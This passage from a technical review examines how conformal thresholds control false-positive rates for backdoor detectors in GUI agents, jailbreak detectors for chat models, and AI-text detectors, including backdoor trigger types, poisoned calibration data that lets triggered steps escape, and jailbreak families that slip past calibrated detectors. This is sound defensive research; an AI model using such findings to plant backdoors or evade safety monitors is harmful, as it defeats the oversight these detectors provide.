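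Kou and colleagues divide their clean steps into four parts. They use the first, F, to calculate the average and spread of clean states, and the second, B₁, to determine the two lines and the gate. They use the third, B₂, to set the alarm threshold and the fourth to measure the FPR.

Data used to fit a score cannot also calibrate it, and F is an extreme example. It has fewer steps than the state has dimensions, so the distance formula puts every step in F at exactly the same distance from the average. With about 580 steps, that distance is about 24, while the gate thresholds from B₁ were around 51 in the five examples Kou and colleagues list. The effect on B₁ is milder because fitting a line makes the errors on its steps only somewhat smaller than the errors on new steps. Once F and B₁ have fixed the score, it treats B₂ and new steps alike, as the conformal ranking argument requires. Screens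 from the same app resemble each other, so all steps from one app go into the same part.

If B₂ contains n steps, the threshold is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score, where the brackets mean rounding up. A step raises an alarm only if its score exceeds the threshold. In these experiments n was between 246 and 359, so the 1% threshold was the second- or third-highest score.

Ties don't break the false-positive guarantee, because the detector flags a step only if its score is strictly above the threshold. About 95% of clean steps tie at minus infinity. At a target FPR of 10%, the threshold would therefore be minus infinity, and the detector would flag only the 5% of clean steps that pass the gate. At a target of 1%, the threshold falls among the scores of the steps that pass, so the ties have no effect.

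Under this rule, a detector with few possible scores can fail to flag anything. SCALE-UP multiplies an image's pixel values and counts how often the model's answer stays the same. So many clean steps had the maximum score that the threshold equalled the maximum, and SCALE-UP flagged no steps, with or without a trigger.

### IDEA's measured false-positive rates

Kou and colleagues planted five kinds of backdoor in copies of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that handles images and text. Patch puts an icon in the corner of the screen, Popup shows a banner, and TypeText uses the icon to make the agent type the attacker's text. Grounding puts the icon in a random place and makes the agent click on it. Adaptive-Blend lays a faint pattern over the whole screen and trains the agent to keep obeying changed instructions.

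The table gives results at a nominal 1% false-positive rate over 20 random splits of the clean data. The intervals come from resampling whole apps, because the splits reuse many of the same steps. The last column is for a simpler detector that scores the decision state by its distance from the clean average.

| Trigger | FPR, IDEA | 95% interval | Worst split | TPR, IDEA | TPR, distance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
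| Patch | 0.6% | 0.36% to 0.96% | 2.1% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Popup | 0.8% | 0.53% to 1.21% | 2.1% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| TypeText | 0.6% | 0.34% to 0.94% | 1.7% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Grounding | 0.8% | 0.42% to 1.11% | 2.0% | 96.2% | 53.2% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 0.7% | 0.38% to 1.09% | 2.3% | 89.8% | 89.1% |

Rounding explains most of the shortfall below 1%. When the threshold is the second- or third-highest of 246 to 359 scores, the expected FPR is between 0.67% and 1.0%. At a nominal 0.5%, the threshold is always the highest score, so the expected FPR is between 0.28% and 0.40%. The measured rates were 0.2% to 0.3%. The worst splits are also unsurprising, because with 300 independent calibration steps, the Beta distribution puts the central 95% of realised rates between 0.2% and 2.4%.

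The 13 detectors in the main comparison, including the distance score, use the same conformal rule, calibrated on B₁ and B₂ together. They all have the same target FPR, so the comparison is of how many triggered steps each one catches. Detectors that distort the input or look only at the agent's output caught less than 10% of triggered steps for every backdoor. On Grounding, the distance score had an AUROC of 0.989 and IDEA had 0.991, but at the 1% threshold IDEA caught almost twice as many triggered steps.

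In a separate test, Kou and colleagues adapted STRIP to these agents and calibrated it conformally on 1,000 clean steps. Its FPR was between 0.2% and 1.1%, in contrast to the rates Lin and colleagues found with the recommended settings. It caught 93.7% of Patch triggers but at most 16.9% of any other kind. A conformal threshold can control a weak score's false-positive rate without making the score better at detecting triggers.

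IDEA's detection rates in the table are probably somewhat inflated, because Kou and colleagues chose the formula for ρ after seeing results for these five backdoors. They then froze the formula and tested two new backdoored models. On one with a new full-screen pattern, IDEA caught 97.5% of triggered steps with an FPR of 0.9%, while the distance score caught 99.8%. On a larger model with the Grounding backdoor, IDEA caught 88.3% with an FPR of 0.8%, while the distance score caught 30.1%.

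The guarantee applies to clean steps as a whole, but the false alarms all occur on unusual screens. A clean step that passes the gate has a 12.5% to 16.5% chance of raising an alarm. False alarms also add up over a task. If 0.7% of clean steps raise an alarm, independently of one another, 13% of clean 20-step tasks will require a person to step in at least once.

An earlier experiment shows why it matters how the data is split. Its clean data came from episodes that overlapped with the agent's training data, and IDEA's FPR was 1.6% to 2.0% at a nominal 1%. These figures come from a single split, however, so an unlucky calibration set could also have contributed. In the stricter experiment, steps from apps the agent had never trained on raised no more alarms than other steps. The FPR was between 0.5% and 0.9% under six harmless changes to the screenshots, such as inverted colours or an added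 banner. None of these changes made more steps pass the gate, so the results do not show what would happen if new kinds of screen looked unusual to the agent.

### RPP and poisoned training examples

RPP, the detector that Lin and colleagues propose, looks for poisoned images before the final model is trained. The operator first trains a preliminary model on the suspect dataset. For each image x, the score is the average change in the model's predicted class probabilities p when random Gaussian noise ε is added:

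average over ε of maxⱼ |pⱼ(x) − pⱼ(x + ε)|.

Lin and colleagues estimate this score from three noisy copies of each image. A trigger keeps the prediction from changing much under noise, so low scores are suspicious. RPP sets the threshold at the ⌈α(n + 1)⌉-th lowest score among n clean calibration images and flags any image that scores at or below it.

The method assumes that the preliminary model has learned the backdoor and that the calibration images are clean and come from the same distribution as the suspect data. Lin and colleagues also present a theorem that is meant to guarantee detection. It assumes that noise lowers the probability of the attacker's target class. Let p be that probability for the image with the trigger, q an upper limit on the chance that the model assigns a noisy copy of the original image to the target class, σ the noise level and ζ the detection threshold. The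 theorem states that RPP will catch any trigger of size at least

σ · (Φ⁻¹(p − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

However, the proof shows the converse, that a score at or below ζ implies a trigger at least this large. A smaller trigger therefore escapes detection, but a larger one may escape too.

A second theorem bounds the FPR by α + 1/(n + 1) for a given calibration set. The bound holds on average over calibration sets, but the realised rate for a particular set follows a Beta distribution, as stated in the proof. With n = 100 and α = 5%, the threshold is the sixth-lowest score. The average FPR is 5.9%, as with CBD's 100 shadow models, but the realised rate exceeds the stated limit of 6.0% for about 44% of calibration sets.

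To check the bound, Lin and colleagues repeatedly split 1,000 clean CIFAR-10 images into calibration and test sets. With 100 calibration images, they report false-positive rates of 4.0% to 5.5%. They call these 95th percentiles, but under the Beta distribution that percentile would be about 10%, so the figures are more likely to be averages.

The main experiments gave much higher rates. With the same n and α, the FPR ranged from 1.2% to 31.2% across four datasets with balanced and unbalanced classes, while RPP caught 84.5% to 100% of images with a simple patch trigger. Chance variation in the calibration sets cannot explain rates near 30%.

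A likely reason is that the preliminary model trained on the suspect images but not on the calibration images. Models tend to be more confident about images they have trained on, so noise changes those predictions less, and clean training images look suspicious next to the calibration set. In the check on 1,000 held-out images, the model had trained on neither group, and the problem did not arise. A different mix of classes in the calibration set could also contribute, but even when Lin and colleagues matched the mix, the FPR on CIFAR-10 ranged from 3.0% to 23.0% across ten kinds of trigger.

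A filter for training data can tolerate more false positives than an alarm that summons a person. A filter that removes 6% of the clean images from a set of 50,000 discards about 3,000 of them, which may be acceptable if it also removes most of 150 poisoned images. The loss matters more if the discarded clean images come mainly from a rare class.

### Poisoned items in the clean reference data

All these thresholds rely on clean reference data, and someone who fears poisoned data may doubt that the reference sample is clean. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, studied what happens to conformal p-values when the calibration set contains n₀ clean items and n₁ unnoticed outliers. They prove that

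FPR ≤ α − n₁/(n₀ + 1) · (1 − α − g),

where g is the expected share of those outliers that score at or below the threshold. The test becomes conservative if g is less than 1 − α, meaning that the outliers land above the threshold more often than the nominal rate for clean items. This should be the case if the detector is reasonably accurate and nobody has designed the outliers to get low scores.

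Outliers in the calibration data can raise the threshold, which causes missed detections. Suppose a detector has 999 calibration items and a 1% false-positive target, so its threshold is the tenth-highest score. If 30 of the items are outliers that score above every clean item, the threshold is the tenth-highest outlier score. The detector then flags no clean item that scores below all the outliers, and it catches a new outlier with probability 10/31, or 32%. With clean calibration data, it would catch nearly all new outliers.

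If the hidden outliers score low instead, the FPR rises only slightly. Adding items to a calibration set cannot lower its tenth-highest score, so the threshold is at least the tenth-highest of the 969 clean scores, and the FPR is at most 10/970, or 1.03%.

For backdoors, missed detections are the greater danger. If ten of the 300 steps in IDEA's B₂ contained the trigger and scored higher than all the clean ones, the detector would catch a new triggered step only 3 times in 11, even if the rest of its clean data were sound. Lin and colleagues assume that attackers cannot tamper with the calibration set.

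Deleting the highest-scoring calibration items to remove outliers also removes some clean items, which lowers the threshold too far. If an operator removes the top 3% of scores and all of them are clean, a nominal 1% FPR becomes about 4%. Bashari and colleagues instead have a person label the m highest-scoring items and remove only the confirmed outliers. They prove that the FPR stays at or below about α + 1/(n₀ + 1) if m is at most α(n + 1) and any remaining outliers tend to score high. With 50 labels and α = 1%, the first condition requires at least 4,999 calibration items.

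They tested this on six image datasets with 50 labels. The table gives averages at a nominal 1%, and the last two columns compare the number of outliers caught with the number caught without cleaning.

| Outliers in calibration set | FPR, no cleaning | FPR, top scores deleted | FPR, labelled outliers deleted | Gain from labelling | Gain from removing all outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 17% | 17% |
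| 3% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 52% | 55% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 0.8% | 79% | 96% |

A clean calibration set built by labeling 50 randomly chosen items is too small for a 1% rule to flag anything.

These tests used ordinary outliers that a person can recognise at a glance, such as photographs of house numbers among pictures of animals and vehicles. Some backdoor attacks use triggers that are hard to see, and a labeller who missed a trigger would leave the poisoned item in the calibration set.

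## Jailbreak detectors calibrated on one kind of prompt and used on another

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a language model comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse. Harmless prompts for calibrating a jailbreak detector are easy to find because researchers have published large collections of instructions written for training chatbots. But these instructions can differ a lot from what people type into a chatbot, so a calibration sample can contain no attacks and still not represent the prompts the detector will be used on.

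*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani et al., 2026) measured the effect of this mismatch on five detectors. Thresholds meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts flagged up to 30% of harmless prompts from real users. Recalibrating on real users' prompts fixed the false-positive rate but showed that the detectors missed most prompts from some kinds of attack.

### The detectors and the prompts

The study uses four chat models with seven or eight billion parameters: Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna. Four of the detectors are model-internal, meaning they use the numbers a chat model computes while processing a prompt.

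The one the study examines most closely is MTK, which Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*. MTK compares each prompt with a fixed bank of 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts, called anchors. At each layer of the chat model, it sorts the anchors by their distance from the new prompt and averages the positions of the ten nearest benign anchors. If mⱼ malicious anchors come before the j-th nearest benign one, this average is

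r = 5.5 + (m₁ + m₂ + … + m₁₀)/10.

If no malicious anchors come before them, the ten benign anchors take positions 1 to 10 and r is 5.5. If three malicious anchors come first, the benign ones take positions 4 to 13 and r is 8.5. An isolation forest trained on benign prompts then gives a high score to any prompt with an unusual sequence of r values across the layers.

GradSafe compares how training on a prompt would change the model's weights with the changes for known safe and unsafe prompts. HiddenDetect checks for internal activity associated with refusals. The fourth detector, a linear probe, is a simple classifier trained on MTK's anchors. The fifth, windowed perplexity, is a baseline that measures how unpredictable the text is without using the chat model's internal state.

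Tehabsim and colleagues set the curated thresholds using 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of instructions written by Databricks employees. They set the real-user thresholds using about 1,000 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a dataset of conversations with a public chatbot. They measured false-positive rates on 500 other ToxicChat prompts and 500 from WildChat, another collection of real conversations. The attacks came from twelve published families, including SAA, Zulu and PAIR, and nobody had adapted them to evade these detectors.

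### Curated thresholds on real users' prompts

On new Dolly prompts, MTK's FPR for Llama-2 stayed close to the nominal 5%. On ToxicChat, the same kind of threshold gave these rates:

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
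| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

The false-positive rate exceeded 5% for 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model, and for 19 of 20 on WildChat too. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference.

A small calibration set could explain part of the excess. With 200 calibration scores and a 5% target, the threshold is roughly the eleventh-highest score. If calibration and test prompts come from the same population, the realised FPR follows a Beta(11, 190) distribution, with a mean of 5.5% and a 95th percentile of 8.3%. Estimating the FPR from only 500 test prompts adds noise. Tehabsim and colleagues put the limit for both sources of noise combined at about 9%, and 16 of the 20 rates in the table are above it. Most remained too high to be explained by chance after a correction for the number of comparisons.

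Calibrating MTK on ToxicChat samples no larger than the Dolly sample gave a lower FPR than the Dolly threshold did, so sample size does not explain the difference. Thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, though not perfectly.

MTK and the linear probe have an additional problem, because 300 of their 800 benign anchors come from Dolly. The calibration set excludes these 300 prompts, but its other Dolly prompts resemble them and so get low scores, which lowers the threshold. This cannot fully explain the high false-positive rates, since windowed perplexity uses no anchors and its rate also exceeded 5% on every model.

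These results do not contradict the main evaluation of MTK by Zhang and colleagues, who used ToxicChat prompts and say they calibrated on some of them. The released code omits that step, so Tehabsim and colleagues could only approximate it. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues set 5% thresholds on 200 Dolly prompts and applied them to OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that sound harmful. The detectors SelfDefend and HSF flagged 55% and 32% of them, but MTK flagged only 2%. A quarter of MTK's benign anchors were prompts of this kind, which probably helped. MTK's Dolly threshold therefore gave a false-positive rate below the target on one new population and above it on another.

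Other safety classifiers have the same weakness. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) set thresholds for a 5% FPR for two ways of scoring unsafe images. The average FPRs were 5.1% and 6.0% on test images from the same benchmark, but 19.5% and 17.4% on a different benchmark. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) moved 5% FPR thresholds between two benchmarks and found FPRs as high as 79%.

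*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a guardrail for AI agents with a threshold that flagged none of 192 harmless calibration replies from either of two models. If the replies were independent, the threshold's FPR would be below about 1.5% with 95% confidence. When the wording of the requests and the format of the source material changed, the guardrail flagged 8% of one model's harmless replies and 36% of the other's.

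Updating the chat model can also shift the null distribution, even if the prompts stay the same. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained linear probes on one version of a model, set thresholds at an FPR of 1%, and used both unchanged on the next version. Across 18 combinations of update and dataset, the FPR at least doubled in ten and fell by at least half in one. The largest increase was from 1.01% to 15.12%, although the AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. Scoring a stored set of harmless prompts with the new model and resetting the threshold restored the target FPR in all nine combinations from the first phase of the study.

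### Detection after recalibration

Calibrating on ToxicChat brought MTK's FPR on new ToxicChat prompts to between 3.2% and 5.4%. It also raised the threshold, and the average TPR over the twelve attack families fell from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama-2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama-3. The linear probe's average TPR on Vicuna fell from 76.5% to 40.3%. Much of the detection at the thresholds calibrated on Dolly had depended on an FPR far above 5%.

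The average combines very different results for different families. On Llama-2, MTK had similar AUROCs for SAA (0.942) and PAIR (0.936), but it caught 11.4% of SAA prompts and 76.8% of PAIR prompts. On Llama-3, its AUROC for SAA was 0.918, but it caught 0.2% of the prompts. The published SAA prompts all contain the same underlying request, so Tehabsim and colleagues also built a version with 850 different requests. MTK caught 11.2% of these on Llama-2 and 0.7% on Llama-3.

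The other model-internal detectors have similar gaps. In 11 of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model, at least one family of 50 or more prompts had an AUROC of at least 0.85 but a TPR below 20%.

At a nominal FPR of 1%, no internal detector's average TPR exceeded 41.6%. MTK on Llama-3 had the highest average AUROC in the study, 0.962, but caught only 17.4% of attacks. On Llama-2, the perplexity baseline had a higher average TPR than MTK (17.1% against 12.5%), despite a much lower average AUROC (0.574 against 0.935). Perplexity ranks most families poorly, but it gives SAA prompts such extreme scores that it catches all of them.

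Calibration also makes commercial and open safety classifiers miss more jailbreaks. *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests* (Punjabi) found that the default thresholds of five classifiers flagged between 5% and 92% of paraphrases of harmless prompts. Punjabi used each prompt's paraphrases to set a separate threshold for that prompt, which requires exchangeability only among versions of the same prompt. This reduced the measured FPR to 11–23%, but detection of jailbreaks fell from 36–100% to 10–42%.

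### Why a high AUROC can accompany a low TPR

For a continuous score, the AUROC is 1 minus the average p-value of the attacks, so an AUROC of 0.942 means an average p-value of 5.8%, just above a 5% cut-off. *Distributed non-disclosive validation of predictive models by a modified ROC-GLM* uses the term "placement value" for a score that, like a p-value, is standardised against one class.

Many different sets of p-values average 5.8%. If every attack had a p-value of 5.8%, a 5% rule would catch none of them. If 90% of attacks had a p-value of 0.1% and the rest had p-values of about 57%, the rule would catch 90%. If the scores for attacks and harmless prompts were normally distributed with equal spreads, it would catch about 72%.

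MTK's scores for SAA on Llama-2 are close to the first case. As the realised FPR rises from 5.4% to 7.6%, the TPR rises from 11.4% to 100%, so almost 90% of the SAA prompts have p-values in that narrow range. Random variation in the calibration sample can therefore greatly affect detection. With 1,000 calibration prompts and a 5% target, the central 95% of realised FPRs runs from 3.8% to 6.5%. On Llama-3, by contrast, the scores are far enough below the threshold that MTK consistently misses SAA.

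Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can exceed a multiple of its average, shows how little an AUROC guarantees. At most a share (1 − AUROC)/α of attacks can have p-values above α, so

TPR ≥ 1 − (1 − AUROC)/α.

At a false-positive rate (α) of 5%, the AUROC must be above 0.95 to guarantee any detection. At 1%, it must be above 0.99 to guarantee any detection and at least 0.995 to guarantee a TPR of 50%.

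Tied scores can also sharply reduce detection at a low FPR. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a safety classifier that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and found that 99.8% of its scores were at 0 or 1, which leaves an operator almost no room to adjust the threshold. With the FPR capped at 1%, the classifier kept only about a tenth of its recall.

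### Reference data that change the score

MTK's anchors determine the scores, and the calibration data then determine the threshold. To test the anchors' influence, Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the 800 malicious anchors with prompts resembling SAA, none of which appeared in the test set. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary malicious prompts from the original anchors' dataset. They retrained the isolation forest and recalibrated the 5% threshold each time. The table gives the TPR for SAA and then the average TPR for the other eleven families, with each entry averaged over three banks of anchors.

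| Replacement anchors | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0%, 61.0% | 0.2%, 78.5% | 43.8%, 47.2% | 1.1%, 56.3% |
| Ordinary malicious prompts | 0.0%, 55.5% | 0.2%, 78.9% | 35.7%, 41.7% | 0.9%, 55.9% |
| Prompts resembling SAA | 70.6%, 56.4% | 100%, 72.7% | 32.4%, 9.5% | 100%, 49.2% |

The new anchors made SAA easy to detect on three models but made the other families somewhat harder to detect. On Mistral, they did not help with SAA and reduced average detection of the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%. An operator who adds examples of a newly discovered attack therefore has to recheck detection of all the other attacks, even if recalibration keeps the FPR at 5%.

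The r values help explain why the effect is hard to predict. On Llama-2, Llama-3 and Vicuna, SAA prompts have fewer malicious anchors ahead of their benign neighbours than harmless prompts do. Zhang and colleagues designed MTK expecting jailbreaks to come close to malicious anchors at some layers, but the isolation forest responds to any unusual pattern, including an unusually benign one.

Results also depend on which anchors are randomly drawn. With the test prompts and the isolation forest held fixed, the TPR for SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100% across draws. The random seeds in MTK's released configuration gave the highest average AUROC of 50 runs on three models and the second-highest on the fourth, so those seeds give better results than a typical draw. Tehabsim and colleagues do not speculate about how the seeds were chosen, and they recommend reporting results over many draws.

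### A bound that holds for any score distribution

Once the score is fixed, an operator can bound the FPR without assuming a shape for the null distribution. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) derive such a bound from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*. The same inequality underlies the uniform margin that Bates and colleagues considered for conformal p-values.

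Let F be the true distribution function of harmless scores and F̂ the share of m independent calibration scores at or below each value. The DKW inequality states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, F̂ and F differ nowhere by more than

u = √(ln(2/δ) / (2m)).

For a target rate q, the operator sets the threshold τ at the lowest score for which F̂(τ) ≥ 1 − q. If the inequality holds, F(τ) is at least 1 − q − u. The FPR is 1 − F(τ), so it is at most q + u.

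With q = 5%, δ = 5% and m = 200, u is √(3.69/400), or 9.6%, and the bound is 14.6%. The table compares DKW bounds with the exact 95th percentile of the realised FPR, which comes from the Beta distribution when scores are continuous.

| Calibration scores | 5% target, DKW | 5% target, exact | 1% target, DKW | 1% target, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 14.6% | 8.3% | 10.6% | 3.1% |
| 1,000 | 9.3% | 6.3% | 5.3% | 1.7% |
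| 10,000 | 6.4% | 5.4% | 2.4% | 1.2% |

The DKW bound is looser than the Beta calculation because it covers every threshold at once and uses the same margin everywhere, even though estimates of F vary most in the middle of the distribution and much less in the tail. The Beta calculation is much more useful for a strict false-positive target fixed in advance.

Neither bound covers a change of population. If harmless prompts in use have a different distribution function G, the realised FPR is

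1 − G(τ) = (1 − F(τ)) + (F(τ) − G(τ)).

Both bounds limit only the first term. The second term is the difference between the two populations at the threshold, and more data from the old population cannot reduce it. MTK's 27.2% false-positive rate on Mistral is well above even the DKW bound of 14.6% for 200 prompts. Reweighting the calibration scores requires information about how the populations differ.

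The second term was large in Chen and colleagues' own experiments. Their detector groups the internal states of safe examples into clusters and scores a new example by its distance from the nearest cluster's centre. They had tens of thousands of held-out safe examples, enough for a DKW margin of at most about one percentage point. But the threshold that flagged 5% of familiar safe examples flagged 12.3% to 92.0% of harmless examples from two new sources, depending on the language model.

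They then labelled 1% of the unsafe examples and 1% of the examples from the new sources, and used them to rescale the scores separately in each cluster. This worked because unsafe examples and new harmless ones tended to fall in different clusters. At the threshold that flagged 5% of familiar safe examples, the FPR on the new sources fell to between 0.2% and 4.1%, while the TPR rose from at most 29.5% to at least 68.1%. They tested the correction on the same two sources that supplied its labelled examples, so the results don't show whether it would work on a third.

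## Detectors of AI-written text and the length of the passage

Teachers, publishers and web platforms use detectors to look for text written by language models. A false positive occurs when a detector flags text that a person wrote, so the writer is wrongly accused. If a detector has an FPR of 1% and its errors are independent, a student who hands in 50 essays they wrote themselves has about a 40% chance of at least one false accusation.

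Human text for calibration is easy to find, especially from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. But a detector's scores on human text vary with the length of the passage, the genre and the author, so a threshold that gives the intended false-positive rate on one kind of writing can give a very different rate on another.

### How the rate changes with length

Many detectors score a passage by averaging a number over its tokens. A log-likelihood detector averages the logarithm of the probability that a language model gives each token. Machine text tends to score higher than human text because it uses more of the tokens that the model rates as likely. A log-rank detector instead uses each token's rank in the model's predictions, ordered by probability. Binoculars uses two related models and divides the log-perplexity of the text under one model by the cross-entropy between the two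 models' predictions. A low ratio indicates machine text, so it counts as a high score.

An average over ten tokens varies more than an average over 200. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, calculate what this does to a fixed threshold. Suppose that the per-token numbers for human text have mean μ and standard deviation σ. Neighbouring tokens are related, so n tokens carry only as much information as ρn independent ones, where ρ is at most 1. The passage's score then has standard deviation σ/√(ρn). If scores are roughly normal, the threshold that gives an FPR of α at length n₀ is

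τ = μ + z · σ/√(ρn₀),

where z is the (1 − α) quantile of the standard normal distribution. At another length n, the threshold lies (τ − μ)/(σ/√(ρn)) standard deviations above the human mean. Both σ and ρ cancel, which leaves

FPR(n) = 1 − Φ(z · √(n/n₀)),

where Φ is the normal distribution function. For α = 1%, z is 2.326. At half the calibration length the threshold is only 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, and the FPR is 5.0%. At a quarter of the length it is 1.163 standard deviations above, and the FPR is 12.2%. At twice the length the FPR drops to 0.05%.

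This version assumes that the human mean is the same at every length. If the mean is μ(n) at length n, the formula becomes

FPR(n) = 1 − Φ(z · √(n/n₀) + √(ρn) · (μ(n₀) − μ(n))/σ).

When short human passages have a lower mean score than long ones, the added term is positive and lowers the FPR. This reduction can be larger than the increase caused by the extra noise.

### Measured rates at a nominal 5%

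Janga and Zhan tested both cases on human passages from Wikipedia, AG News and Amazon reviews, all written before chatbots were publicly available. They cut each passage to its first 10, 20, 30, 50, 100 or 200 tokens. The table shows the FPR when the threshold is set on 200-token passages, alongside the FPR predicted for a stable mean.

| Tokens | Log-likelihood | Binoculars | Predicted, stable mean |
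|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 29.4% | 36% |
| 20 | 1.3% | 24.0% | 30% |
| 30 | 2.0% | 21.9% | 26% |
| 50 | 3.5% | 16.7% | 21% |
| 100 | 3.4% | 19.1% | 12% |
| 200 | 5.8% | 6.8% | 5% |

The mean Binoculars score of human text was the same at every length, so the simple formula applies. It overshoots at ten tokens because the scores of short passages vary less than the formula assumes.

The mean log-likelihood of human text fell from −3.46 at 200 tokens to −5.48 at ten, probably because the model has little context for predicting a passage's opening words. The standard deviation rose from 0.42 to 1.37. The 200-token threshold is about −3.46 + 1.645 × 0.42, or −2.77, which is almost two standard deviations above the ten-token mean. The predicted FPR for ten-token passages is therefore about 2.5%, and the measured rate was lower. The same threshold also misses nearly all short machine text,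 which an operator who tracked only false positives would not notice.

The mix of genres changed along with the length. Few AG News articles reach 200 tokens, so news made up only 2.5% of the 200-token passages but a third of the shorter ones. The Binoculars rate jumped more between 200 and 100 tokens than the formula predicts, and the change in genre may explain some of that jump.

### Why a fitted normal curve misses the tail

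An operator could fit a normal curve to the human scores at each length and use its 95th percentile as the threshold. For Binoculars, this gave an FPR of 1.1% to 3.2% instead of the intended 5%. Its human scores are skewed, with a long tail of very low scores and a short tail of the high scores that get text flagged. The low scores inflate the standard deviation, which pushes the fitted percentile above the true one. The opposite skew would have caused too many false alarms. The normal curve fits log-likelihood and log-rank scores much better, but an operator has to check the tail to know that. Setting the threshold by ranking the human scores avoids the problem, because it makes no assumption about the shape of their distribution.

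### A separate threshold for each length

Janga and Zhan sort passages into bins by length and compute each passage's conformal p-value from the human passages in its bin. The conformal guarantee of an average FPR of at most α then holds within each bin. They acknowledge that *Reliably Bounding False Positives* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) had already used this method. That paper sets one conformal threshold per length interval, by default 100 tokens wide.

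With one threshold per length, the average FPR over 300 random splits of the data was between 4.93% and 5.02% for every detector and length. When a bin covers a wide range of lengths, the FPR again varies with length. When Janga and Zhan pooled all lengths from 10 to 100 tokens, the Binoculars FPR fell from 10.6% at 10 tokens to 1.4% at 100, while the log-likelihood FPR rose from 2.1% to 8.3%.

Dividing passages into narrower length bins takes more data, because each bin needs its own full calibration set. At a nominal FPR of 1%, a bin needs at least 99 human passages to flag anything and about 1,000 to keep the realised FPR reasonably close to the target. Six bins of 1,000 passages require 6,000, and calibrating them separately for eight genres requires 48,000.

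Janga and Zhan point out that their proof does not cover saving data by comparing each new passage with the calibration passages nearest to it in length, because the calibration set then depends on the passage under test. Their short passages also differ from many real ones, because a ten-token passage in their data is the opening of a longer document. A complete ten-token comment may score differently.

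### When to abstain

Correct calibration does not make a short passage informative. These are the true-positive rates with a separate 5% threshold for each length, on text from two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B:

| Tokens | Log-likelihood | Log-rank | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.7% | 2.9% | 10.5% |
| 50 | 9.7% | 9.4% | 21.6% |
| 100 | 20.8% | 21.1% | 29.3% |
| 200 | 36.3% | 37.0% | 59.1% |

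At ten tokens, the log-likelihood detector flags a smaller share of machine-written passages than of human-written ones, so a flag slightly lowers the odds that a machine wrote the passage. At 200 tokens, a flag from Binoculars multiplies those odds by about 12.

Janga and Zhan therefore add a rule for withholding verdicts. For each bin, they estimate the TPR on machine text and calculate an upper confidence bound. If the bound is below the operator's chosen minimum, the system returns "insufficient evidence at this length" for every passage in the bin. The rule depends only on the new passage's length, not its score, so the false-positive guarantee still holds for the passages that get a verdict.

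With a minimum TPR of 80%, the system abstained in every case. With a minimum of 50%, it gave verdicts only for Binoculars at 200 tokens, and with 30%, it gave them for all three detectors, but only at 200 tokens. The rule is lenient because it withholds a verdict only when the data show that the detector is too weak. An operator who wants evidence that the detector is strong enough should use the lower confidence bound.

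The false-positive guarantee requires only human text, but the decision to abstain also depends on the machine text in the test. At 200 tokens, the log-likelihood detector caught 61.1% of Llama's passages and 11.5% of Mistral's. The combined detection rate is far from the rate for either model, and it is a poor guide to the rate for a model outside the test.

How long a passage would have to be follows from the same normal approximation. Let μ₀ and σ₀ describe the per-token numbers for human text, and μ₁ and σ₁ those for machine text. A detector with false-positive rate α reaches a true-positive rate of 1 − β when

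n ≥ (1/ρ) · ((z₁₋α · σ₀ + z₁₋β · σ₁)/(μ₁ − μ₀))².

Halving the gap between the means quadruples the required length. For the log-likelihood detector, extrapolating from the 200-token data gives a required length of about 1,100 tokens for a TPR of 80% at an FPR of 5%. This estimate is rough because the formula treats the means as constant, but they change with length.

### Genres and other groups within a bin

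A threshold calibrated on a mixture of sources controls the FPR for the mixture as a whole, not for each source. At 50 tokens, the pooled log-likelihood threshold had an overall FPR of 4.9%, but it flagged 13.2% of Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of AG News passages. The three sources were about equally common, so roughly nine in ten false positives were Wikipedia passages. The overall FPR also depends on the mixture staying the same, so a site that publishes only encyclopaedia entries would have an FPR of 13.2%.

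Small groups are especially exposed to false positives. Keevers (2020), in *Uniform Calibration of Anomaly Detectors with Multiple Sub-Classes for Robust Performance*, gives an example in which 97% of harmless items come from one normal distribution and 3% from another, far away. A detector that flags the least common values at an overall FPR of 5% can flag nearly every item in the small group, with the large group accounting for only the remaining two percentage points or so.

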